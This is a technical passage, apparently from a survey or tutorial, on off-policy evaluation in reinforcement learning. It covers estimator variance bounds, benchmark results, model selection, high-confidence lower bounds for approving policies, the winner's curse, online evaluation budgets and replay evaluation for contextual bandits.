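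With several steps, the bound depends on what the analyst can assume about the task. In the two-step example it is 0 because nothing about the environment is random. If each reward instead had random noise with a variance of 1, the bound would be 4.33/n when the second reward might depend on the entire history. If the second reward depended only on the current state and action, the analyst could use state ratios, and the bound would fall to 3.28/n. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that, as episodes get longer, the bound generally grows exponentially without the Markov property but only polynomially with it.

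Knowing the logging probabilities exactly does not lower either bound. It helps the analyst reach the bound, but a good enough estimate can also help.

Standard doubly robust estimation can reach the lower bound for tasks where the whole history matters, but not for Markov tasks, because its weights still depend on the entire history. The double reinforcement learning estimator reaches the bound for Markov tasks by replacing the products in the doubly robust formula with state ratios. On the original example with the 0.8 model, this change reduces the variance from 0.16/n to about 0.06/n. Marginalized importance sampling alone generally doesn't reach the bound, even with accurate ratios, because it has no model to account for the predictable part of the rewards.

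The model and the ratios do not have to be very accurate for this. Uehara and colleagues state that, when the analyst fits them on separate data, it is enough for both errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories. The two errors multiply in the final estimate, so with 10,000 trajectories, an error of 0.1 in each would add an error on the order of 0.01, about the size of the unavoidable sampling error. Flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks can therefore be accurate enough, although they learn more slowly than a simple model of the correct form.

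The bound is lower still if the environment follows the same rules at every step, because data from any step help predict all the others. One long trajectory can then be enough for a consistent estimate, which matters for a health app with few users but thousands of decisions for each. According to *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), many importance sampling and doubly robust methods do not fully use this regularity, so their errors shrink more slowly as the trajectory gets longer. The paper presents the first estimator that reaches the bound.

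## How accurate are offline estimates in practice?

In the two-step example, several OPE methods were about as accurate as rollouts, but they can be far off on harder tasks. In a 2026 test on simulated robots, even well-chosen estimates were off by an average of about 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies' true values. Errors come mainly from long episodes, target policies that differ greatly from the logging policy, and logs that leave out important actions or causes.

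### Long episodes

Suppose the two-step example runs for 20 steps. The logging policy still picks A half the time, and the target policy picks it 90% of the time, so the target policy's value is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Each step multiplies a trajectory's importance weight by 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The mean squared weight therefore grows at each step by a factor of

(1.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 1.64

and after 20 steps it is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000.

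The **effective sample size** expresses the resulting loss of information as a number of trajectories:

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals n, the number of trajectories, if all the importance weights are the same, and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. Because the weights average 1, it is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. A log of 100,000 trajectories with a mean squared weight of about 20,000 therefore has an effective sample size of about five.

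The log contains very few trajectories like those of the target policy. About two-thirds of the target policy's trajectories have at least 18 As, compared with one in 5,000 logged trajectories. A trajectory of 20 As has a weight of about 127,000. If a log of 100,000 trajectories contains one, it alone adds about 25 to the ordinary importance sampling estimate, although no policy can earn more than 20. The method's typical error with a log of this size is 8.8. Marginalized importance sampling, which compares states instead of whole histories, has a typical error of 0.013 on the same log.

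The loss depends heavily on how much the two policies differ:

| Target policy's probability of A | Effective size of a 100,000-trajectory log |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 46,000 |
| 0.7 | about 5,100 |
| 0.8 | about 210 |
| 0.9 | about 5 |

Jiang and Xie give a general error bound for importance sampling that scales as √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest importance ratio at a single step, H is the number of steps, and n is the number of logged trajectories. The bound can grow exponentially with H, and weighted and doubly robust versions have broadly the same problem. It stays manageable only if C exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/H, which restricts the method to policies very close to the logging policy.

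Differences between policies can matter more than the length of the episode. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, made an easy task harder in two ways that gave the same worst-case weight. The estimates became ten times less accurate when they lengthened the episodes and 100 times less accurate when they made the policies more different. Where the policies differ also matters. In a simulated home-visiting program that Rawat uses to test estimators, the mean squared ratio for one decision is 1.64 for a family in one state and 1.06 in another. Over 20 decisions, the first factor would compound to 20,000 and the second to about 3.

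Analysts can treat a low effective sample size as a warning. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, suggest discarding estimated state ratios whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of the actual sample size. But the effective sample size can be misleadingly high, because trajectories missing from the log cannot lower it. In the 20-step example, about nine in ten logs of 100,000 trajectories contain no trajectory of 20 As. If all other kinds of trajectory appear in their expected proportions in such a log, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 18 instead of five.

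### Actions and states missing from the log

Suppose the logging policy in the two-step example always picks B at the second step. If A's reward at that step could be anything from 0 to 1, the target policy's value could be anything from 0.9 to 1.8, and more data from this logging policy would not narrow the range. Each estimator still returns a single number. Ordinary importance sampling converges to 0.09 and per-decision importance sampling to 0.9, while fitted Q evaluation (FQE) depends on what its model predicts for the missing action.

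Outside judgments can improve offline estimates when an action is rare in the data but not absent. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) studies one-step problems in which an analyst pays experts or language models to judge what an action would have led to. The judgments affect only the reward model inside a doubly robust estimator, so mistaken judgments do not bias the final estimate. In two simulated tasks, carefully choosing which judgments to buy reduced the mean squared error by 21% and 11% compared with buying none.

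Too many judgments can make the estimate worse. Suppose an action succeeds about 50% of the time, the logging policy took it 10% of the time, and the log has four success-or-failure outcomes for it. If judgments are as noisy as real outcomes, the paper's formula implies that a first judgment improves the estimate if its bias is below about 0.53. An unlimited number improves it only if the bias is below about 0.24, because the judgments eventually outweigh the four real outcomes.

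Value-function methods such as FQE avoid multiplying weights along a trajectory, but they can also need enormous amounts of data. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) study tasks where the true value function of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and they assume that the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression works well in this setting when there is only one step, but they prove that with H steps any method may need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. For ten features and 20 steps, this is about 95 trillion samples, ignoring constants.

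Errors can grow by a constant factor at each step because each regression uses predictions from the step after it. The hard tasks have only two actions and roughly d × H states, so a log with plenty of examples of both actions in every state would be enough for accurate evaluation. But a log can cover every feature and still omit states that the target policy visits. Wang and colleagues conclude that accurate evaluation requires either a log closer to what the target policy would encounter or stronger assumptions about the value functions, such as Bellman completeness.

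### Hidden causes, unknown probabilities and change

A hidden cause can reverse the sign of an offline estimate. In the earlier hospital example, the drug raised recovery by 10 percentage points, but the estimate from the log was that it lowered recovery by 14. Voloshin and colleagues expect such errors to be common when people rather than algorithms made the logged decisions.

One remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites work that applies this idea to OPE. Suppose the hospital assigns patients to two doctors at random. One gives the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and the other gives it to 90% and 30%. Overall, the first doctor treats 50% of patients and 65% recover, while the second treats 60% and 66% recover. Treating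 ten percentage points more patients raised recovery by one point, which implies that the drug raises a patient's chance of recovery by ten points. This is correct, even though the records don't show who was severely ill. But the method works only if the doctors don't differ in any other way that affects recovery, which we can't confirm from the log.

Estimating the logging probabilities adds another source of error. It improved the result in the two-step example because the logging policy was simple, but small errors multiply over a long task. If an analyst estimates A's probability as 0.475 instead of 0.5, the weight of a trajectory of 20 As is 2.8 times what it should be. Voloshin and colleagues found that estimated probabilities could make doubly robust methods less accurate than purely model-based ones, especially with little data. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff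 of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and reported more accurate importance sampling and doubly robust estimates than an earlier benchmark that estimated the probabilities.

Even a perfect offline estimate describes only the period when the data were collected. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) proposes an estimator for one-step tasks whose rewards change over time. The analyst chooses a feature of time that should also matter in the future, such as whether a day falls on a weekend. Suppose a recommendation policy would earn 0.10 per visit on weekdays and 0.20 at weekends. A standard estimate from a full week of data would be about 0.13. To predict next Saturday's value, the new estimator sets the weights of weekday visits to 0 and multiplies those of weekend visits by 7/2, which gives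 0.20. It also uses a regression model to adjust for other changes over time.

This reduces the usable data from seven days to two, which increases the variance. The method also assumes that the past contains periods like the one being predicted.

### Low error does not guarantee a good ranking

Researchers test estimators on tasks where they can also run the target policies and measure their values directly. They use three main measures of accuracy:

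- **Mean squared error** is the average squared difference between the estimates and the true values.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of the estimates with the true order of the policies. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed.
- **Regret@k** is the value of the best policy minus the value of the best one among the k policies with the highest estimates. It is zero if those k include the best policy.

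The measures can disagree sharply, as in this example with four policies:

| Policy | True value | Estimator X | Estimator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Q | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| R | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| S | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

X has a mean squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.002 for Y. But X ranks the policies perfectly because it overestimates all of them by the same amount. Y's errors are larger than the differences between the policies' values, and they reverse the order. Y's regret@1 is therefore 0.06, the largest possible.

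An estimator can also rank policies well overall but put a bad one first. If it orders 20 policies correctly except that it puts the worst one first, its rank correlation is still 0.71. Its regret@1 is the worst possible, but its regret@2 is zero because the true best policy comes second.

### Two benchmarks from 2021

Voloshin and colleagues built the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite and used it to compare 33 methods in eight environments, ranging from small artificial graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. They measured each target policy's true value with 10,000 rollouts. Their main measure was mean squared error divided by the square of the true value. They also counted how often each method came within 10% of the best one under the same conditions.

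No method won consistently. The most frequent near-winner was MAGIC combined with FQE, at 30.0%, followed by FQE alone at 23.7% and a state-ratio method at 19.0%. Even the leader was therefore not close to the best in 70% of conditions. The results depended on the task:

| Conditions | Methods that did well |
|---|---|
| Little data | FQE |
| Long episodes or very different policies, with few states | State ratios |
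| Important information missing from the state, with plenty of data | Doubly robust methods and MAGIC |
| Random transitions or rewards | FQE and other direct methods, especially with little data |

Among the importance sampling methods, the weighted per-decision version usually did best. Enduro, with episodes of 1,000 steps, was the hardest test. None of the direct methods convincingly beat averaging the logged returns, which amounts to assuming that the target and logging policies are equally good.

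Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied choosing between policies for robot control. Their benchmark, Deep OPE, has 10 to 96 target policies for each task, and they ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its value. The reported rank correlation between the offline estimates and these values was 0.69 on tasks where the data came from agents in training, which had tried a wide range of actions, and the target policies were trained on those same data. It was 0.25 on tasks where the data came from more varied sources, such as random actions or human demonstrations, and most target policies were trained separately.

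In the first group, FQE and learned models of the environment clearly beat the methods based on importance weights. In the second group, FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better. On maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, no method had a low error, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero. One learned model gave all the policies similar values on tasks where it did badly, while FQE typically failed by greatly overestimating poor policies.

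The two benchmarks gave conflicting results for learned models, which were often among the worst direct methods in the Caltech suite. Differences in the models and tasks may explain this. Fu and colleagues used large neural networks on robot tasks with plenty of data, and found that implementation details alone could change the results considerably. It is therefore hard to conclude from either study that one family of estimators is best in general.

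Later papers test newer methods in the same format as Deep OPE. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which generates artificial trajectories with a diffusion model, and *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) both measure error, rank correlation and regret@1 on robot tasks from the same collection of datasets.

### Choosing an estimator without knowing the answer

FQE and learned models have many settings, such as the size of the neural network and how long to train it. An analyst cannot simply choose them by cross-validation, because the held-out data do not contain the policy's true value. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because an estimator used to tune the learning algorithm must itself be tuned by something else. Researchers running a benchmark can avoid the problem because they have the true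 policy values, which a real user lacks. Fu and colleagues used these values to tune one of their methods on one task, then kept those settings for the others.

An obvious substitute is to check a value function Q one step at a time. The one-step error is the predicted value before a step minus the sum of the reward received and the predicted value afterwards. When outcomes are random, the Q with the smallest average squared error can be wrong. Suppose a first step leads with equal probability to a good state, followed by a reward of 2, or a bad state, followed by a reward of 0. Without discounting, the true values of the starting, good and bad states are 1, 2 and 0. A wrong candidate that gives them values of 1, 1.5 and 0.5 has a smaller average squared error than the true values.

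The true values have one-step errors of ±1 at the first step and 0 at the second, so their average squared error is 0.5. The wrong candidate has errors of ±0.5 at both steps, which gives a lower average squared error of 0.25. It scores better because it predicts a smaller difference between the good and bad states, which reduces the error caused by the random outcome of the first step. Removing this distortion directly would take two independent outcomes from the same situation, which a log rarely contains.

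Bellman tournaments avoid squaring the one-step errors. For the true Q, these errors average zero for every state and action, so they still average zero after being multiplied by any function of the state and action. LSTD-Tournament, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses the candidates themselves as these functions. It scores each candidate by the largest absolute average across the functions and selects the candidate with the lowest score.

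In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues proposed using the differences between candidates instead. In the example, the wrong candidate differs from the true values by 0 in the starting state, −0.5 in the good state and 0.5 in the bad state. Multiplying its one-step errors by these differences gives an average of 0 at the first step and 0.25 at the second, or 0.125 overall. The true values score 0, so the method selects them. The full method also subtracts a penalty based on the size of each difference, so that comparing a good candidate with a very poor one does not unfairly worsen the good candidate's score.

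The new selection method was tested on data that Liu and colleagues had released for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the main set of tests, the estimate it chose had an average error of 1.78 in units of return, compared with 2.46 for the better version of LSTD-Tournament and 6.75 for squared one-step error. On Deep OPE, 60 versions of FQE were trained for each of 220 combinations of task, dataset and target policy. There, the new method's average error was 0.599 of the gap between the best and worst policies, slightly worse than LSTD-Tournament's 0.587 but better than the 0.733 for squared one-step error.

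These errors are large. Always guessing the midpoint between the values of the best and worst policies would give an error of at most 0.5 of the gap. An analyst with only a log doesn't know those values, but the comparison shows how little the estimates can be trusted on these tasks. Since the tournament methods performed almost equally, the main limitation may be the candidates or the data rather than the tournament method. The theoretical guarantees only compare the chosen candidate with the best one available.

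Comparing value functions in a tournament does not determine every setting, such as how much to rely on importance weights. In one-step tasks, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tunes such settings by estimating the mean squared error from the logged data. This requires estimating the bias, which is also the difficulty with MAGIC.

### Four estimates of the same improvement

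Analysts often report several estimators together. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used intensive-care records to train policies for adjusting ventilators, with a decision every four hours for up to 72 hours. The reward favored raising low blood oxygen and penalized aggressive ventilator settings. They compared policies that used only measurements, such as heart rate, with policies that also used doctors' and nurses' notes. They tried two ways of separating new information in the notes from repeated text, one using numerical representations of the notes and the other comparing sentences.

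All four estimators favored the policies that used the processed notes:

| Estimator | Estimated gain, numerical method | Estimated gain, sentence method |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Learned model of the environment | 0.73 | 0.75 |

All the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, but for the numerical method, the largest estimate was six times the smallest. At least one of the four estimates must therefore be off by 0.3 or more. The spread does not show which one, and the true gain could lie outside the range of the estimates. FQE had narrower intervals than the two methods based on importance weights, but the intervals reflect variation between patients, not bias from a wrong model.

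The disagreement has two plausible causes. Weng and colleagues note that a learned model can be too optimistic when a policy leads to situations that are rare in the records. Importance sampling gives a patient's whole trajectory a weight of zero if the clinicians departed from the learned policy even once, because that policy always picks a single setting. If each decision independently had a 70% chance of matching the policy, all 18 would match for only about three patients in 2,000.

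The four estimators' agreement that the notes help is some evidence, but weaker than agreement among four independent studies, because all four use the same patients and the same definition of reward. The weighted doubly robust method also includes the FQE estimate and uses the same estimated logging probabilities as importance sampling. If clinicians responded to something missing from both the measurements and the notes, all four estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

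## How are offline estimates used to choose and approve a policy?

An analyst can use offline estimates to rank candidate policies, decide whether to replace the current policy, or choose a learning algorithm's settings. An error that leads to the wrong choice in one of these decisions may be harmless in another.

Ranking requires only that good policies end up near the top, so an error that affects every candidate equally does no harm.

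To decide whether to approve a new policy, an analyst compares its estimated value with a fixed number, the value of the current policy, so an error in the estimate can change the decision. An overestimate may lead to a worse policy being used on patients or customers, while an underestimate only keeps the current policy in place for longer. The analyst therefore needs a lower bound that the new policy's true value very probably exceeds.

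Choosing settings, such as the learning rate, is also a ranking problem, often with dozens of combinations to compare. If the winning policy itself will be used, only its value matters. But if the operator will retrain every month with the chosen settings, the analyst should average over several training runs for each combination.

### Approving a policy with a lower bound

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a high-confidence lower bound on a candidate policy's value from importance-weighted returns. The operator approves the candidate only if this bound is above the current policy's value.

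The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If every weighted return w × G lies between 0 and L, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ estimate − L × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

In the two-step example, the largest weighted return is 3.24 × 2 = 6.48. With 1,000 trajectories and a 5% risk of error, the margin is 6.48 × √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.25. An estimate of 1.8 then gives a lower bound of 1.55. The candidate passes because this bound is above the logging policy's value of 1.0.

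Operators usually have to estimate the current policy's value too. If the current policy collected the log, they can bound the improvement directly from the average of (w − 1) × G. In the example, (w − 1) × G ranges from −0.64 to 4.48, which gives a margin of about 0.20 and a lower bound of 0.60 on the improvement.

The 5% limits how often a policy that is no better than the current one passes the test, not the share of approved policies that are no better. Suppose an operator tests 100 candidates, each on its own data. Ten are better than the current policy, and five of them pass. If 5% of the other 90 pass, nearly half of the approvals are mistakes.

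The bound remains valid if the log lacks some of the candidate's actions, provided that no return is negative. Trajectories with those actions add nothing to the estimate, so it is too low on average and the operator is more likely to keep the current policy. The bound does not account for hidden causes or changes in the environment, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

### Tighter bounds for longer tasks

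Hoeffding's bound is useless in the 20-step version of the example. The largest possible weighted return is about 2.5 million, so even 100,000 trajectories leave a margin of about 9,900, when the policy's actual return can be at most 20. The target policy's value is 18 and the logging policy's is 10, so getting the margin below the difference of 8 would take about 150 billion trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues derived a tighter bound by capping each weighted return at a cutoff c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The margin then depends on c and the measured variance instead of the enormous maximum weighted return. A cutoff that is too low reduces the average too much, and one that is too high makes the margin large again, so they chose c using a twentieth of the trajectories and computed the bound from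 the rest.

One study compared four bounds on a 20-step version of mountain car, a standard control task, using 100,000 trajectories. It scaled returns to between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the measured variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
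| Capped returns | 0.154 |

In the 20-step example, the capped bound would typically be about 5 with 100,000 trajectories, which is still below the logging policy's average return of 10. Passing 10 would take about a million trajectories. Changing the estimator helps much more. If the analyst knows that the agent is always in the same state, marginalized importance sampling weights each reward by at most 1.8, so no trajectory can contribute more than 36. Even Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound of about 16.6 from 1,000 trajectories.

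Thomas and colleagues also tested an advertising policy in a simulator built from a large company's website data. The current policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory and the new one 0.086, about 12% more. Two million trajectories gave a lower bound of 0.077, enough to pass but possibly too small a gain to justify the cost of switching. With three million more, the bound rose to 0.0803, a gain of 5%. (A strict analyst would allow half the risk at each of the two checks.)

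Many analysts accept approximate bounds instead. Jiang and Li observe that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations, which would shrink the two-step margin from 0.25 to 0.14. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the log to estimate how much the average varies. In a second paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tested these methods on simulated data with a few very large values. The strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended, but that rate is not guaranteed on other data.

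Other methods suit particular kinds of log. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with a learned model of the environment. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) constructs intervals for logs whose logging policies are unknown. For one-step recommendation tasks, *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) combines several estimators, accounting for the data they share. On logs from a fashion website, the combined interval was 47% as wide as the best single estimator's, a reduction that would otherwise take more than four times as much data. Jeunen left the direct method out of that combination because its bias can make the interval misleadingly narrow.

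### The highest of many estimates

The highest of many offline estimates is too high on average, as is the best score among many checkpoints. In offline evaluation, some candidates' estimates are also much noisier than others', so picking the highest estimate favors the policies that are hardest to evaluate from the log. Suppose 20 policies all have a true value of 1. Ten resemble the logging policy and have standard errors of 0.05, and the other ten differ from it greatly and have standard errors of 0.5. One of the noisy ten will have the highest estimate more than 99% of the time, and that estimate will average about 1.77.

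Economists call this optimism the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that some researchers measure it by comparing the winning estimate with the chosen option's true value, while others compare the estimate with the value of the truly best option. The first comparison is the relevant one for forecasting what a chosen policy will earn.

Testing many candidates also makes false approvals more likely. If 20 candidates are no better than the current policy and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The analyst can correct for this by dividing the allowed risk by the number of candidates. With Hoeffding's bound, this correction increases the margin modestly. For candidates with the same range as in the two-step example, the margin rises from 0.25 for one candidate to 0.35 for 20 and 0.46 for 1,000.

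The correction requires a fixed list of candidates, but a learning algorithm may search through infinitely many policies. Testing the chosen policy on fresh data solves this problem. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses a fifth of the trajectories to pick one candidate and tests it once on the rest. In the two-step example, this leaves 800 of the 1,000 trajectories for the test, and the margin is 0.28. The main drawback is that the algorithm has only 200 trajectories to find a good candidate.

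### Fresh data do not fix a wrong model

Splitting the data makes an importance-weighted estimate trustworthy if the logging probabilities are known, but it does not do the same for the direct method. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this with an example like the following. A treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from randomly chosen doses. The line's typical error is only about 0.06, but it predicts a benefit of 0.995 at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is 0. An algorithm that maximizes the predicted benefit will choose that dose. Refitting the line to fresh data gives the same line and therefore the same overestimate.

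Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to improve decisions and reported the gain. All but two estimated the gain with a model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy. To see how large the error could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. The standard model-based method still estimated an employment gain of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that published studies had estimated for real refugees. The simulation does not show that those published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind those studies established gains by a method that does not depend on a model.

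An analyst who knows the logging probabilities can still use such a model inside a doubly robust estimate, which corrects its errors.

### Policies that can pass the test

The available log may not provide enough evidence to approve the most valuable policy. In the 20-step example, a cautious candidate that picks A with probability 0.6 has a value of 12, compared with 18 for the target policy and 10 for the logging policy. With 1,000 trajectories and ordinary importance sampling, the cautious candidate's improvement over the logging policy is about 3.7 standard errors, which is convincing evidence, while the target policy's is only 0.09. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a learning method that searches for policies that balance expected value against the expected strength of the evidence.

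An operator can also approve the cautious policy first, collect data with it and then consider a bolder one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* automates this process. On mountain car, with 200 trajectories and an approximate bound, improving in stages gave average returns between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for improving once from one batch of data. However, the risk adds up across stages, so five approvals at 5% risk each could carry up to a 25% risk that at least one was a mistake. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes a similar automatic process for one-step tasks, based on lower and upper bounds.

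### From the log to a live test

Companies often use logged data to shortlist policies, then run a limited live test. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Apostolopoulos et al., 2021) describes this process for Facebook's login page. When someone fails to log in, the site can either text them a code, which costs money, or ask them to try again. For three weeks, the site chose between the two at random. The researchers trained several models on the resulting log, checked them for signs of unstable training and ranked them with a doubly robust estimator. They then tested the top-ranked model live for a month.

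The table shows the results relative to always asking people to try again.

| Policy | Monthly engagement | Cost of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Always send a code | +2.81% | +120% |
| Previous system | +2.58% | +81.1% |
| New policy | +2.55% | +70.3% |

In the live test, engagement was about the same as with the previous system, and the cost per unit of engagement was 5.9% lower. Half as many people turned off password-reset notifications, an effect that was not part of the reward.

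The conditions were unusually good for OPE. About 80% of the logged sequences had only one step, and each action had a logging probability of 0.5, so the importance weight for a one-step sequence could not exceed 2. However, monthly engagement was 0.7% lower when actions were chosen at random than under the learned policy. The first live test included only the top-ranked model, so it could not show whether the offline ranking of the others was right.

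In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) use logs from ordinary A/B tests to decide whether a company should switch to an experiment that adapts to each person. In one simulation, a treatment raises the success rate from 10% to 80% in one group of customers, lowers it from 80% to 10% in another and makes no difference in a third. Doubly robust estimates from 3,000 logged outcomes were clearly higher for adaptive policies than for policies that treat everyone the same way. The researchers then ran the policies on 500 more simulated customers. The adaptive policies had regrets between 0 and 6, compared with about 117 for the fixed ones.

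The estimates were less useful for choosing among the adaptive policies, whose values were close together. Alves and colleagues therefore recommend using OPE for rough screening rather than for ranking similar policies. Adaptive policies came out clearly ahead on an advertising log of 2.5 million records, but not on an email marketing log of 64,000. They ran no live test on real customers, and their simulator used the same success rates as the log, so the agreement between the two stages is a best case.

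### How many policies can be tried live?

The number of policies an operator can try live also affects which learning algorithm to use. Suppose one algorithm produces three policies worth 10, 20 and 60, and another produces three worth 38, 40 and 42. An operator who can run only one policy, picked at random, expects 30 from the first algorithm and 40 from the second. If the operator can try two random policies and keep the better one, the expected values are 46.7 and 41.3, so the first algorithm becomes the better choice.

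Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, found such reversals in published results. They calculated the expected value of the best policy found when an operator tries B policies at random, and called B the online evaluation budget. On a simulated hopping robot, plain imitation of the logged actions scored 1,794 with a budget of one, and CQL scored 1,773. With a budget of three, imitation led by 2,179 to 2,072. With a budget of 30, CQL reached 2,832, while imitation stayed at 2,179 because the benchmark had only three versions of it. Imitation was also often the better choice on small budgets in other tasks, including energy management and finance. They also found that picking policies at random could compete with offline selection methods when the budget was small.

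Their calculation assumes that trying a policy reveals its true value. Jackson and colleagues later counted single episodes instead, each of which gives only a noisy score. They compared ten algorithms on nine datasets. No algorithm did well on every dataset, but two newer ones, ReBRAC and IQL, stood out. ReBRAC had the highest score at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL did on four. Outside the walking and running tasks, the three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never beat imitation at any budget.

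They also found that trying a few more policies can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one policy always earns 50, while several others earn 100 in 30% of episodes and 10 in the rest, for an average of 37. If the operator tries the steady policy and one erratic policy once each, the erratic one looks better 30% of the time. With three erratic policies, the chance that at least one looks better is 66%. Repeated trials of the same policies eventually correct the mistake.

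Recent papers report results by evaluation budget, and the order of the algorithms does not always change with the budget. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on six datasets and finds the same order at every budget up to 200 evaluations. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reports a success rate of 80% after 35 evaluation episodes and 84% after 200, so most of the benefit of tuning came early.

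*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes TOReL for operators who cannot try any policies before choosing one. TOReL chooses a learning algorithm's settings from logged data alone. On one simulated walking robot, tuning by live trials did not match TOReL's result within the number of episodes tested.

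## Can logged data show how a learning algorithm would have performed?

A log can usually show the early part of an algorithm's learning curve but rarely the rest, because the algorithm's later policies depend on the data its earlier policies collected. For example, if agent G is unlucky in its first 20 trials, it commits to the worse action and never gathers more data on the better one. A log that another agent collected does not contain that run.

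OPE requires a target policy specified in advance, but nobody knows beforehand which policies a learning algorithm will adopt. *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Frujeri et al., 2022) calls the harder task of evaluating such an algorithm from logged data "offline learner simulation". The simulation has to give the algorithm the same distribution of experience as it would have had in the real environment.

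Training on 70% of the log and testing the resulting policy on the other 30% does not show how a learning algorithm would have performed. As Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the algorithm would have collected different training data if it had chosen the actions itself. The same objection applies to Sequential Evaluation, which Sujit and colleagues designed for algorithms that learn from other agents' data. Importance weights don't solve the problem either, because the whole learning process counts as one long trajectory, and a log of uniformly random choices between two actions matches a particular sequence of 1,000 choices with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

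### Replay

Researchers at Yahoo developed a simple method called replay for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information (the context) before each choice. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) sketched the method, and Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, analyzed and tested it. In its basic form, the logging policy must have chosen every action with equal probability. The analyst then goes through the log one event at a time:

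1. Show the algorithm the logged context and ask which action it would take.
2. If its choice matches the logged action, reveal the logged reward, let the algorithm learn from it and add the reward to the total.
3. If its choice differs, discard the event and leave the algorithm exactly as it was.
4. At the end, divide the total reward by the number of events kept.

With K actions, the algorithm's choice matches the logged action with probability 1/K, regardless of the context or what the algorithm has learned so far. The kept events are therefore a fair sample of contexts and rewards, and Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of kept events is as likely in replay as in a live run. Replay discards the events that don't match, so with 10 actions, a million logged events leave about 100,000 usable steps.

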